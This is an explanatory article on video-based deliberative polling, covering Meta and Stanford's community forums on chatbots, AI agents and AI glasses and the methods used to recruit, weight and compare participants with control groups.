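# Video deliberation for eliciting considered public judgements about AI behaviour

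## What a considered judgement is and how video came to be used to collect it

Video deliberation is a method of public consultation in which a sample of ordinary people read about an issue, discuss it in small groups by video call, put questions to experts and then give their opinions. Since 2023, technology companies, researchers and Taiwan's digital ministry have used it to ask how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave and what rules should govern it. Some of the questions concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others concern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip.

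A considered judgement is the opinion a person holds after learning about an issue and weighing arguments on several sides with others. Collecting considered judgements takes far more time and money than running an ordinary opinion poll, so it is worth doing only if the results differ.

### What an ordinary poll records

If an interviewer asks whether chatbots should imitate human emotions, most people will answer, including many who have never considered the question. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, recounts how he compared people's answers to the same question two years apart and found them unstable. The correlations were about what they would be if a small share of people never changed their answer and a far larger share answered at random. According to McKinsey's *What the people think when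 they're really thinking*, George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist, and they gave their views on it. Luskin and his co-authors suspect that people less often invent an opinion outright than give a thin one with a little thought behind it.

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, attributes this to "rational ignorance", according to Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Deliberative Polling Project*. Studying an issue takes time that most people can spend better elsewhere.

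Questions about AI tend to get thin answers because many people are asked them before they have used an AI product. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend of discussion about chatbots held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023. Roughly four in ten participants had never used a chatbot beforehand, even though they had volunteered to spend a weekend discussing the subject. Far more people have tried one since, but that doesn't mean they have thought about how a chatbot should treat, for example, a lonely teenager.

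Better questionnaires help a little. The World Values Survey, for example, lets people answer that they have not heard of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) separates those answers from favourable and unfavourable views, and warns that a person who answers "don't know" may well have heard of AI. But the extra option only filters out people who have never heard of AI. The results still include people who know the term but make up a view on the spot.

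Fishkin's remedy was to ask what the public would think under "good conditions". Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022), in *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, name two such conditions: accurate and balanced information, and discussion with people of differing views in which everyone feels free to speak. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set five standards for the discussion itself:

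- informed: reasonably accurate facts support the arguments;
- balanced: contrary arguments meet each argument;
- conscientious: people talk and listen with civility;
- substantive: people judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it;
- comprehensive: every view that a significant part of the population holds gets attention.

All five concern procedure. The participants do not have to agree, or to reason from any particular principle.

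Fishkin's deliberative poll estimates what the public would think with more information and reflection, whereas an ordinary poll estimates what it thinks now. Most of the public will never have that information or reflection, so the estimate is hypothetical. It also depends on the conditions the organisers supply. A different booklet or panel of experts might have led the same people to different conclusions, so the method relies heavily on checking the materials for balance.

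Some political scientists doubt that there is a gap worth measuring between the public's actual preferences and its informed ones. Luskin and colleagues describe two versions of this doubt and reject both. In the stronger version, people use mental shortcuts to reach the preferences they would hold if they were well informed. In the weaker version, individuals make errors, but these cancel out across the population. The shortcut argument seems less convincing for AI than for tax or crime, because a voter can borrow a view on tax from a trusted party, but few parties have a position on whether a chatbot should sound human.

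### Mini-publics, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble a population, who meet to discuss an issue on its behalf. Market research focus groups, by contrast, explore attitudes through unstandardised questions, as Bradburn (1998) points out, and their organisers do not usually try to measure whether taking part changed anyone's mind.

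The two most relevant kinds of mini-public here are the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, members answer the same private survey before and after deliberating, and they don't need to agree. A citizens' assembly meets for longer and ends by adopting shared recommendations.

Deliberative polls and assemblies handle dissent differently. Suppose one member thinks chatbots should never discuss a user's health, and everyone else disagrees. In a deliberative poll, that member enters a low rating on a private form, and it is averaged with the others. In an assembly, the member has to argue for a change of wording, and either wins it or loses the vote. Assemblies usually settle their text by majority, and many attach a minority report. The text can contain ideas that no organiser had thought of, whereas a deliberative poll produces numerical answers to questions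 its participants did not write.

*Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls commissioned by public authorities. The assemblies averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks, while the polls averaged 226 members and 1.6 days. These averages come from only six assemblies and fourteen polls, all held in person, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite these limits. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 citizen members, who considered five subjects, including abortion and climate change. The government called a referendum on abortion after receiving their recommendations.

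### One deliberative poll from first survey to last

The weekend on chatbots that Chang and colleagues describe was a deliberative poll that Stanford ran for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in October 2023. Participants in each of the four countries deliberated separately in their own language, so this account follows only the Americans.

The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 4,082 US adults from its online panel and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of the 1,357 who said yes, the organisers invited 968 and kept the other 389 as a control group of comparable people who would answer the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. Any shift in opinion caused by the news should also appear in the control group.

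Those who had accepted then received briefing materials, which set out balanced arguments for and against each proposal. A proposal is a single statement about what AI should do, which participants usually rate from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). This poll had 38 proposals. The materials were 50 pages long, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet that sent an observer, and they also explained how chatbots work. An advisory committee had vetted them.

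On Saturday 28 October the participants logged on from home, and the software placed them in video rooms of about 8 to 12 people. There was no human moderator. A recorded voice announced each proposal, and anyone who wanted to speak clicked a button to join a queue. In the room the observer watched, one proposal was that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. The first speaker had no problem with it and brought up the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. The next speaker found the idea creepy, but then said it might do less harm than prostitution.

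Near the end of the discussion, the participants in each room agreed on questions for the experts. Everyone then moved to a plenary session, where a panel of six experts answered questions from the rooms. The whole sequence took about three hours, and on Sunday the participants repeated it with a second set of proposals.

The second survey then repeated the proposals from the first. In the United States, 393 participants and 238 members of the control group completed it. The poll's results are the ratings of each proposal before and after the discussions, alongside the control group's ratings. Nobody asked the discussion groups to reach a verdict.

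### From Manchester to the video platform

Fishkin developed the idea of deliberative polling in 1988, and the first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers had questioned a random sample of 869 British voters, and 301 of them came for the weekend, drawn by a good hotel, £50 and the prospect of appearing on television. They spent about five and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators and another five questioning experts and members of Parliament. Channel 4 broadcast a two-hour programme about the weekend.

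By 2017 Fishkin's centre at Stanford, now the Deliberative Democracy Lab, had organised more than 50 such events in person, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) note in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. One of them considered a change to Mongolia's constitution. Regulated electric utilities sponsored eight of the first eighteen deliberative polls, regional events held mostly in Texas, to learn how the public wanted to meet future energy needs. Democracy Technologies describes Meta as the first private company to start a deliberative poll about its own products, but the utilities had come close to doing so in the 1990s.

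Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, put the cost of bringing a national sample together in person at six and sometimes seven figures, including travel, hotels, meals and fees. Early attempts to move deliberation online used message boards or live text chat, which excluded people who could not type, according to Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*.

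The first online deliberative poll therefore used voice. Luskin and colleagues also hoped that hearing each other would let participants form some of the bonds that people form in person. From December 2002 to January 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, 280 Americans discussed their country's role in the world in hour-long sessions, twice a week for four weeks. About a third had no home computer with internet access, so the organisers gave them one. The software had a queue for the microphone, much as the present platform does. A parallel poll on the same questions took place in person in Philadelphia. The online version still needed a trained moderator for every group, which limited how far it could grow.

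The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs in a web browser and replaces the human moderator with software rules and group votes. Fishkin's lab built it with the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, a Stanford engineering group under Ashish Goel, and began small pilots in 2018. The platform's first event with more than 100 people was in April 2020, when 157 participants discussed the future of solar power in Tokyo. Three more events of that size followed the same year, as the pandemic pushed meetings online.

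### The first technology company, 2022

Meta began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. In November of that year, Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) announced a much larger forum, and in December participants from 32 countries met on the Stanford platform to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. They considered how far the owner of a virtual world should police private, "members-only" spaces that people enter by mutual consent.

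Counts of this forum's languages and participants vary. Gelauff and colleagues list 19 languages and 7,863 people, counting everyone the software assigned to a room. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives 23 languages and more than 6,300 deliberators, and Meta gives a sample of 6,488. Most of the gap in participant numbers probably comes from people who joined a room but did not complete both surveys. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta believed the forum was the largest single deliberative exercise ever. Česnulaitytė records a larger one in 2015, when about 10,000 people in 76 national panels discussed climate policy on one day, though some participants had selected themselves.

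The participants rated 56 proposals. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Support for warning users who enter a space with a record of repeated bullying rose from 76 to 85 per cent. Harsher measures had less support; 43 per cent favoured removing such spaces altogether, up from 39. These figures show the changes among participants, without subtracting those in the control group. The sample represented the world's social media users outside China. Meta says the forum played a direct part in its decision to offer "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to people who build public virtual worlds.

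### The turn to AI

By December 2025 more than 30,000 people had deliberated on the Stanford platform. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events with at least 100 participants, some of them classroom exercises. Eleven of these events name AI in their topic, all of them among the 26 held since October 2023. Companies account for only some of the eleven. Others dealt with AI in American high schools, AI regulation in Taiwan and the use of AI in Brazilian public legal aid. An earlier event, held in Norway in 2022, also produced a study of attitudes to AI in public services.

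Sources number the company forums differently, so dates identify them more reliably. Chang and colleagues call the October 2023 event Meta's second, while Democracy Technologies, which counts the climate pilot, calls it the third. The samples below are the ones Meta publishes. The last forum served six companies, including Meta.

| Forum | Date | Countries | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation pilot | 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
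| 2022 virtual-reality forum | December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| 2023 chatbot forum | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| 2024 agents forum | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| 2025 industry-wide forum (AI agents) | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 |

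## Turning a question about AI behaviour into proposals people can discuss

Participants in these forums rate proposals that other people have written, so the results depend heavily on the drafting. For example, one subject of the 2023 chatbot forum was disclosure. A company that makes a chatbot has to decide whether to tell people they are talking to software, and how often. Someone who saw a notice at registration may forget it after months of nightly conversations. A notice with every reply interrupts the conversation, and people may soon stop reading it.

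Companies make choices like this whenever they build a model. According to Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta and similar companies supply "values" that guide their models, and those values should reflect viewpoints from across society. Meta puts a topic to a forum if it is significant for society and technology, poses a real dilemma or divides opinion, and has several possible solutions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Disclosure easily qualifies, since every chatbot maker faces the question.

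### From the dilemma to a survey item

The overall question in 2023 was which principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. Chang and colleagues group the 38 proposals under twelve narrower questions, one of which is when a chatbot should say that it is a bot. Participants chose one of four answers: every time it replies, periodically (for example, every few questions), when the user first registers, or never.

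The survey's full wording of the "never" option described a notice as unnecessary, "as users should assume responses are AI-generated". None of the other three options included a reason. A participant who opposed notices for another reason, perhaps because they spoil the illusion of a character, had to accept this one or choose a different option.

The question format also affected the result. Participants rated most of the other proposals separately and could support as many as they liked. On disclosure they could pick only one answer, so the three options that involved a notice competed with each other. About 95 per cent of the Americans chose one of those three after deliberating, but no single option reached 40 per cent. Separate ratings would have made the broad support for disclosure easier to see, but would not have forced participants to decide how often a notice should appear.

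To compare participants with the control group, Chang and colleagues averaged the responses, apparently by numbering the four possible answers from one to four. Among Americans, the average rose by 0.2 relative to the control group because they moved away from a notice at every reply and towards less frequent notices. Chang and colleagues labelled the average as a proposal that chatbots should inform users, so the rise looks like growing support for disclosure.

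### Who writes the briefing and who checks it

During the event, participants could also watch video versions of the briefing and its arguments for and against each proposal. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, created the educational materials for 2023. Some participants knew much more about generative AI than others, and the materials were meant to give everyone the same starting point. The advisory committee that vetted the materials also supplied many of the experts for the plenary sessions.

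Meta says it develops its forum materials with Stanford and other outside experts. This means the sponsor helps write the materials, and the outside experts are the main protection against bias.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the reviewers for the 2025 industry-wide forum included two American non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University and a technology institute in Jodhpur. The Indian academics were well placed to notice examples that would make sense only to Americans. Some reviewers also sat on the expert panels. This is convenient because they already know the material, but it removes a safeguard, since panellists from the same group may well miss any argument the reviewers overlooked. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the companies' forum,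 so it was not a completely independent reviewer.

In the same month, Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on the forum's 319 American participants. Their briefing defined "frontier AI" and "AI wearables" and described the technology's uses and limitations before setting out the proposals. Before the event, participants could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials and would not answer unrelated questions. A little over half used it. Limiting the chatbot to the briefing keeps unvetted claims out of the preparation, but it also means participants cannot use the chatbot to learn about arguments the briefing omits.

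### How a condition can decide the answer

Many of the 2023 proposals came in pairs that differed by a condition. In one pair, the first proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations "even if the user is not informed", and the second was that they should do so "if the user is informed". After a weekend of deliberation, 34 per cent of Americans favoured the first version and 75 per cent the second. This 41-point gap was roughly four times the change in American support for the first version during the deliberation, which was a fall of about 10 points.

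Designers have good reason to include such conditions, because they need to know which safeguard would make a practice acceptable, and participants would otherwise have to guess whether one existed. But the proposal doesn't define "informed". One participant might imagine a clear message on the screen and another a line in the terms of service, and both would give the same rating.

A second pair of proposals concerned whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. Under the first, it would use those of the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records" and their treatment of marginalised groups. Under the second, it would use them unless they conflicted with fundamental human rights or marginalised some groups. After deliberation, 30 per cent of German participants supported the first and 70 per cent supported the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants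 cared less about whether a source was local, national or international than about its respect for human rights. That may be true, but the wording made this result likely, because few people will endorse a statement that dismisses human rights. The closest to a neutral version was a proposal that chatbots should take their information primarily from national organisations, which did not mention human rights and was approved by 51 per cent of German participants.

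Some proposals differed from each other in several phrases at once. One would let informed users treat chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Another would allow any use "within legal bounds", whether or not users were informed. In Brazil, 38 per cent favoured the first and 64 per cent the second. The mention of romance probably put people off the first proposal, and the reference to the law may have reassured them about the second. These explanations are more plausible than a preference for uninformed users, but the ratings can't separate the effects of the different phrases. The organisers could have isolated each effect by showing each wording to a random half of the sample, but every participant rated both proposals.

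Some proposals also included a benefit in their wording. Chatbots would use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and would respond to emotional cues to offer "the greatest potential support". A company might also use either practice to keep people talking for longer, but none of the proposals participants rated described that purpose.

These details are easy to miss because the main results often shorten the proposals. In the main results, for example, one proposal is that chatbots should cite users' local media and national organisations even if this contradicts the maker's values. The fuller version begins with a justification, "To ensure information is culturally relevant", which could itself have won some support.

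### What makes AI hard to brief people on

AI products change quickly. The 2023 forum dealt with chatbots that produced text, but by October 2024 Meta and Stanford wanted to ask about agents and about systems that generate images, audio and video. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes agents as "performing actions for you, or on your behalf", which draws attention to the person the agent serves. Someone dealing with another person's or a company's agent may see different problems.

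Asking about principles is one way to cope with the pace of change, and Meta calls its forums "principles-based". A principle such as openness with users will outlast any particular product, but it gives engineers little guidance. For the 2024 agents forum, the organisers moved from foundational principles to specific trade-offs, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The forum considered nineteen proposals, half as many as the year before. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes how the organisers turned consent into concrete options for an agent's memory: users could actively choose each time, the agent could ask them only once, or it could remember by default.

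In October 2025, Stanford held a national deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the proposals came from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not focus on generative AI, so experience with ChatGPT would have helped participants only a little.

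Proposals taken from a statute are specific, but the statute may change. According to a summary published by the New Mexico Legislature, the Colorado law requires developers of high-risk systems to state on their websites which systems they offer and how they manage the risk of discrimination. It also requires "deployers", the organisations that use the systems, to have a risk management policy. Legislators postponed enforcement from February to the end of June 2026, as Government Technology reported. Then in March 2026 a working group agreed unanimously on a plan to rewrite the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. After a rewrite, a participant's view of whether developers or deployers should bear responsibility could still be useful, but a rating of one particular duty might not be.

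Inexperience is harder to fix with a briefing. In the forum on AI glasses, 58 per cent of the Americans spent no time on a typical day using AI for work or school, and Stanford concluded that firsthand experience of wearables would help people understand what the devices can do. The briefing and discussions taught participants more about terms than about how the technology works. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent, while the share who knew what kind of data large language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. Drafters therefore can't assume that participants will work out the technical consequences of a proposal.

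Asking about concrete situations can reveal differences that a single general question would hide. The organisers of the AI glasses forum asked separately who should decide how people use the glasses in public places, at work or school, and in private settings. After deliberating, 24 per cent of American participants supported having no rules in public, 17 per cent at work or school, and 45 per cent in private.

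The organisers also repeated some questions for an imagined future, ten years away, in which AI glasses are common. The answers hardly changed. The proposal that wearers should control what the glasses process and capture received an average rating of 8.6 for the present and 8.5 for the future. Stanford takes this as a sign that people value control in both cases, but participants may have been unable to picture that future and simply repeated their earlier answers.

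### What the agenda leaves out

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, the public announcement of the 2023 forum, named three risks: misuse, worker displacement and human dependency on AI tools. It said participants would discuss "how tech companies should develop AI chatbots". The proposals on romance and emotional cues related to dependency, but none of the twelve questions was about jobs or misuse such as fraud.

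The forum also did not ask whether companies should develop chatbots at all. The 2025 industry-wide forum had a similar limit. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Some AI researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. A participant who came to agree with them could oppose particular uses, but the guiding questions did not cover whether companies should build agents at all.

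In the forum on AI glasses, participants rated three ways for the glasses to capture what is around them: the glasses could decide alone, they could ask the wearer's permission, or the wearer could direct every capture. In the discussions, many participants raised the concern that bystanders might not want to be recorded, but none of the three proposals gave bystanders a say. So although support for the wearer's control was very high, we can infer little from it about what participants thought the wearer owed to other people.

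Still, a narrow agenda does not always favour the company. In 2023 participants could support training chatbots to refuse romantic relationships, which would rule out a possible product. In the glasses forum they could choose government control over use in public, which could lead to a ban.

The organisers give practical reasons for their choice of questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* presents the 2025 forum as a way to consult people on product and policy decisions that involve "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers". On this view, participants who have to weigh options give more considered answers than people who react to a technology in general, and companies learn what users want. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that the matter is urgent because companies are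 already deploying agents, and so are deciding the agents' limits whether or not anyone consults the public.

This is a good argument for asking about safeguards now, but people who support a safeguard don't necessarily support the product. Someone may want agents to seek approval before every payment and still wish companies had never released them.

Trade-offs can also mislead participants. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that some are unnecessary, while others are inherent. For example, closer oversight of an agent requires more effort from the user. If a briefing presents an avoidable trade-off as a fixed one, participants will choose between two benefits that engineers could have provided together. Reviewers with technical knowledge are most likely to catch this mistake, but they can only do so before the survey is final.

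Organisers can also begin with the risks. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, which consulted a sample of Americans, the organisers wrote "seed statements" so that the first participants had something to vote on. They asked which kinds of harm mattered most, and how much weight to give to who uses a system or is affected by it. They framed the statements so that the answers could guide the design of tests for AI systems.

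## Recruiting participants and measuring how far discussion changes their opinions

Once the proposals are final, the organisers have to find people to rate them and work out which changes in the ratings came from the event, since people often answer differently when asked the same question again. The 2023 chatbot forum is a good case for studying both problems because Chang and colleagues published figures for every stage of recruitment and for each proposal.

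### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

The organisers wanted about 200 participants in each of the four countries and got nearly twice as many. YouGov recruited each national sample separately.

| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
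| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Participants in the final count | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Control group in the final count | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

About a third of the people YouGov interviewed said they were interested. 39 per cent of those the organisers then invited are in the final count. Turnout was highest in Spain, at 44 per cent, and lowest in Brazil, at 32 per cent.

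Few people left once they had started. Gelauff and colleagues report that the software assigned 1,602 people to a room, only 57 more than the final count. Nearly all the losses came earlier, when people declined or showed interest but did not log on. A national deliberation on AI in India shrank in a similar way. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 entered the treatment or control group, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation.

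The 1,545 participants were 9.4 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed, who had already joined a survey panel and agreed to answer questions. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 deliberative poll on AI in public services, for which Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population. Of these, 207 took part, which is less than 1 per cent. The two rates aren't comparable, because YouGov's leaves out everyone who would never join a panel.

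### Panels and weights

YouGov's panels are opt-in, meaning members sign themselves up. According to Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, people enter opt-in samples through adverts on social media, through websites that reward them for answering surveys, or by joining a panel themselves. A probability panel instead recruits from a random draw of the population, so nobody can volunteer for it.

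In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of American adults, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources. It then checked the answers against high-quality government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health and family life. The opt-in samples had twice the average error of the probability panels. The study covered only Americans, so the gap could be larger or smaller in Brazil, Germany or Spain. This method can't measure the error on the forum's own questions, because there are no government data on matters such as how many people want chatbots to remember their conversations.

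Survey researchers disagree about how much it still matters whether a sample is drawn at random. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a random draw no longer guarantees an accurate sample. They work for Verasight, a survey firm that uses both random and non-random sampling.

Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which counts some people as more than one person and others as less than one. YouGov used a method called raking. For example, a sample of 100 people might contain 40 male graduates, 20 other men, 20 female graduates and 20 other women. If half the population are women and 40 per cent are graduates, the sample has too few women and far too many graduates.

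Raking first gives each woman a weight of 1.25 and each man a weight of 0.83. Women and men now each make up half of the weighted sample, but graduates still make up 58 per cent. Next it lowers every graduate's weight and raises everyone else's until graduates make up 40 per cent. This raises the share of women to 53 per cent, so the procedure adjusts for sex again, then education, and repeats until both match their targets. In the end, each male graduate counts as about 0.6 of a person and each woman without a degree as about 1.7.

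YouGov aimed to match the population's mix of age and gender, its education levels and, in the United States, its racial mix. It weighted participants and controls separately.

In the example, 20 women without degrees are weighted to count as 34. That works if their views are similar to those of the women without degrees who did not take part. If they came because AI already fascinated them, raking gives people with that interest even more weight. Interest in AI was not among YouGov's targets, so the weights could not correct for it directly. In Germany, Chang and colleagues also had no data on education beyond secondary school, which made it hard to correct for a surplus of university graduates. Their conclusion that weighting makes the results generalisable to each country's population is too strong. Langer Research Associates (2026), a polling firm, cites eight studies to support its conclusion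 that such adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

A random draw does not solve the problem either, because people can still decline. The Norwegian team could compare participants with non-participants because official registers cover both. The supplement to their paper, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), shows that 61 per cent of participants had higher education, against 36 per cent of non-participants, and about 81 per cent had voted in the previous national election, against 69 per cent. People over 70 were under-represented, while the mix of genders and incomes was close to the population's. Weighting the sample by age, gender and county hardly changed the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the weights left out education and voting, where the gaps were among the largest.

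Such figures show who declined but not why. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed people who had refused to join three Belgian mini-publics. Their reasons matter for weighting. People who stay away because they are busy may have much the same views on AI as everyone else, but if people stay away because they distrust the company paying for the event, the sample will lack those critics.

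Organisers can influence who accepts an invitation. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the programme of a Norwegian research project's closing conference, summarises an experiment on this by Arnesen and Skiple. People were more willing to attend if they were paid more, if the invitation was based on random selection, and if they would not have to reveal their attitudes publicly. The last finding favours the deliberative poll's private survey. In *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone say that who accepts is still an open research question. They compare people who joined the 2023 chatbot forum in different waves of recruitment, because those who needed several invitations may reveal something about those who never came.

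### The control group and the people who stayed away

The controls had also expressed interest in the event, so the two groups should have been about equally keen at the start. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Polarization* that assignment to the two groups was random. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average in every respect, including traits nobody measured, which raking cannot do.

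That protection applied to the 3,974 people the organisers invited and the 1,502 they held back as controls. It weakened afterwards because the two groups lost people at different rates. Participants had to give up much of a weekend, and 39 per cent of those invited did so. Controls only had to fill in another survey, and 74 per cent did. The final control group therefore still includes many people who would not have attended if invited, while the participant group has lost such people.

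The standard way to avoid this problem is to survey everyone invited, including those who stayed away, and compare them with all of the controls (an intention-to-treat analysis). The organisers could not do this because they sent the second survey only to invitees who attended. They would also have needed a larger sample to detect the smaller average change. If four in ten invitees attend and the event moves each attendee by half a point, the average among all invitees moves by only 0.2 points.

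Control participants who only fill in surveys may also be easier to fake than people on a video call. Westwood built an AI program whose survey answers are as coherent and plausible as a person's (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025), though Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the danger.

To check whether the two groups were still alike, Chang and colleagues compared their ratings before the event. The groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but on 13 out of 36 in Germany. The largest German gap was on whether informed users should be free to treat chatbots however they like, including romantically. Ratings averaged 4.8 in the control group and 3.8 among participants.

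Chang and colleagues consider the German differences small, because both groups were on the same side of the scale's midpoint or close to it. But the gap on romance was larger than any effect of deliberation they found in Germany. The two groups were similar in age, gender and education, so these don't seem to explain the gap. Uneven attendance is a more likely cause, although the published figures aren't enough to prove it.

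Because this check compares two groups of volunteers, it can reveal a poor match between participants and controls, but not whether either group resembles the rest of the country. The natural way to test that is to compare both groups with the 10,868 people who answered YouGov's first survey and did not express interest.

### Subtracting the control group's change

The difference in differences is the change among participants minus the change in the control group over the same period:

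*Difference in differences = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)*

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations even if the user is not informed. American participants gave it an average of 5.11 out of 10 before the event and 4.15 afterwards, a fall of 0.97 when calculated from the unrounded averages. The control group's average fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. The participants' average therefore fell by about 0.6 more than the control group's, a difference in differences that Chang and colleagues report as −0.595.

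| Country | Participants: before and after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Opinions changed by almost the same amount among Brazilian and American participants. In the United States, however, the control group, which read no briefing and had no discussion, showed more than a third of the same fall. The Brazilian control group moved very slightly in the opposite direction, so subtracting its change makes the effect slightly larger. German participants changed nearly as much as the Americans, but subtracting the control group's change halves the effect, and what remains is not statistically significant.

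Apart from the news, the first survey may also prompt the control group to think about the issues, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Goyal and colleagues found signs of it in the 2023 data. The control group's answers generally converged slightly, and they became more spread out on only one of the 44 opinion questions.

American participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals in a simple comparison of before and after, but on only four once the control group's change is subtracted. This is partly because the controls' ratings also changed significantly on four proposals, without deliberation, and partly because the subtraction adds the random error of a second group. For example, American support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.54 among participants and 0.12 among controls. The remaining 0.42 could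 well be a real effect, but the samples were too small to establish it.

Difference in differences assumes that participants would have changed as much as the controls if they had not deliberated. The two groups can start from different ratings, but the assumption is then less plausible, as in Germany, partly because of regression to the mean. A group whose first average is unusually low, partly by chance, will tend to score higher the next time even if nothing happens in between. Individual answers in these surveys vary a lot by chance. Even among the controls, Goyal and colleagues found that high initial ratings tended to fall and low ones tended to rise.

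Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on proposals where participants and controls already differed at the start. In all five, the group that started lower rose relative to the other. The largest was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants started 0.7 points below the controls and rose by 0.48, while the controls fell by 0.53. Chang and colleagues attribute the total of 1.0 to the forum, but more than half of it came from the change among controls, who did not take part. Regression to the mean is a plausible explanation for some of this.

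The Brazilian result on past conversations is more convincing. The participants there also started 0.67 points below the controls, but they moved further away, whereas regression to the mean would have moved them closer.

The difference in differences measures the combined effect of everything participants experienced, so even a perfect control group would not isolate the effect of discussion. Participants also had the briefing and heard the experts, and many tried a chatbot for the first time. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 per cent between the surveys. *Experimental methods* describes a design that could separate some of these effects, in which the controls write down their own thoughts while the others deliberate. Any remaining difference would then come from talking rather than from thinking alone.

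The calculation also leaves out people who began with no opinion, because they have no first rating to subtract. They include some of the people the event helped most. Among participants in 2023, "no opinion" fell from 9 to 6 per cent of answers, while among controls it stayed at 8 per cent.

### How many effects chance would produce

The published tables mark a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if deliberation had no effect. With 36 proposals tested in each country, chance alone would produce about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 significant results per country, or about seven across all four.

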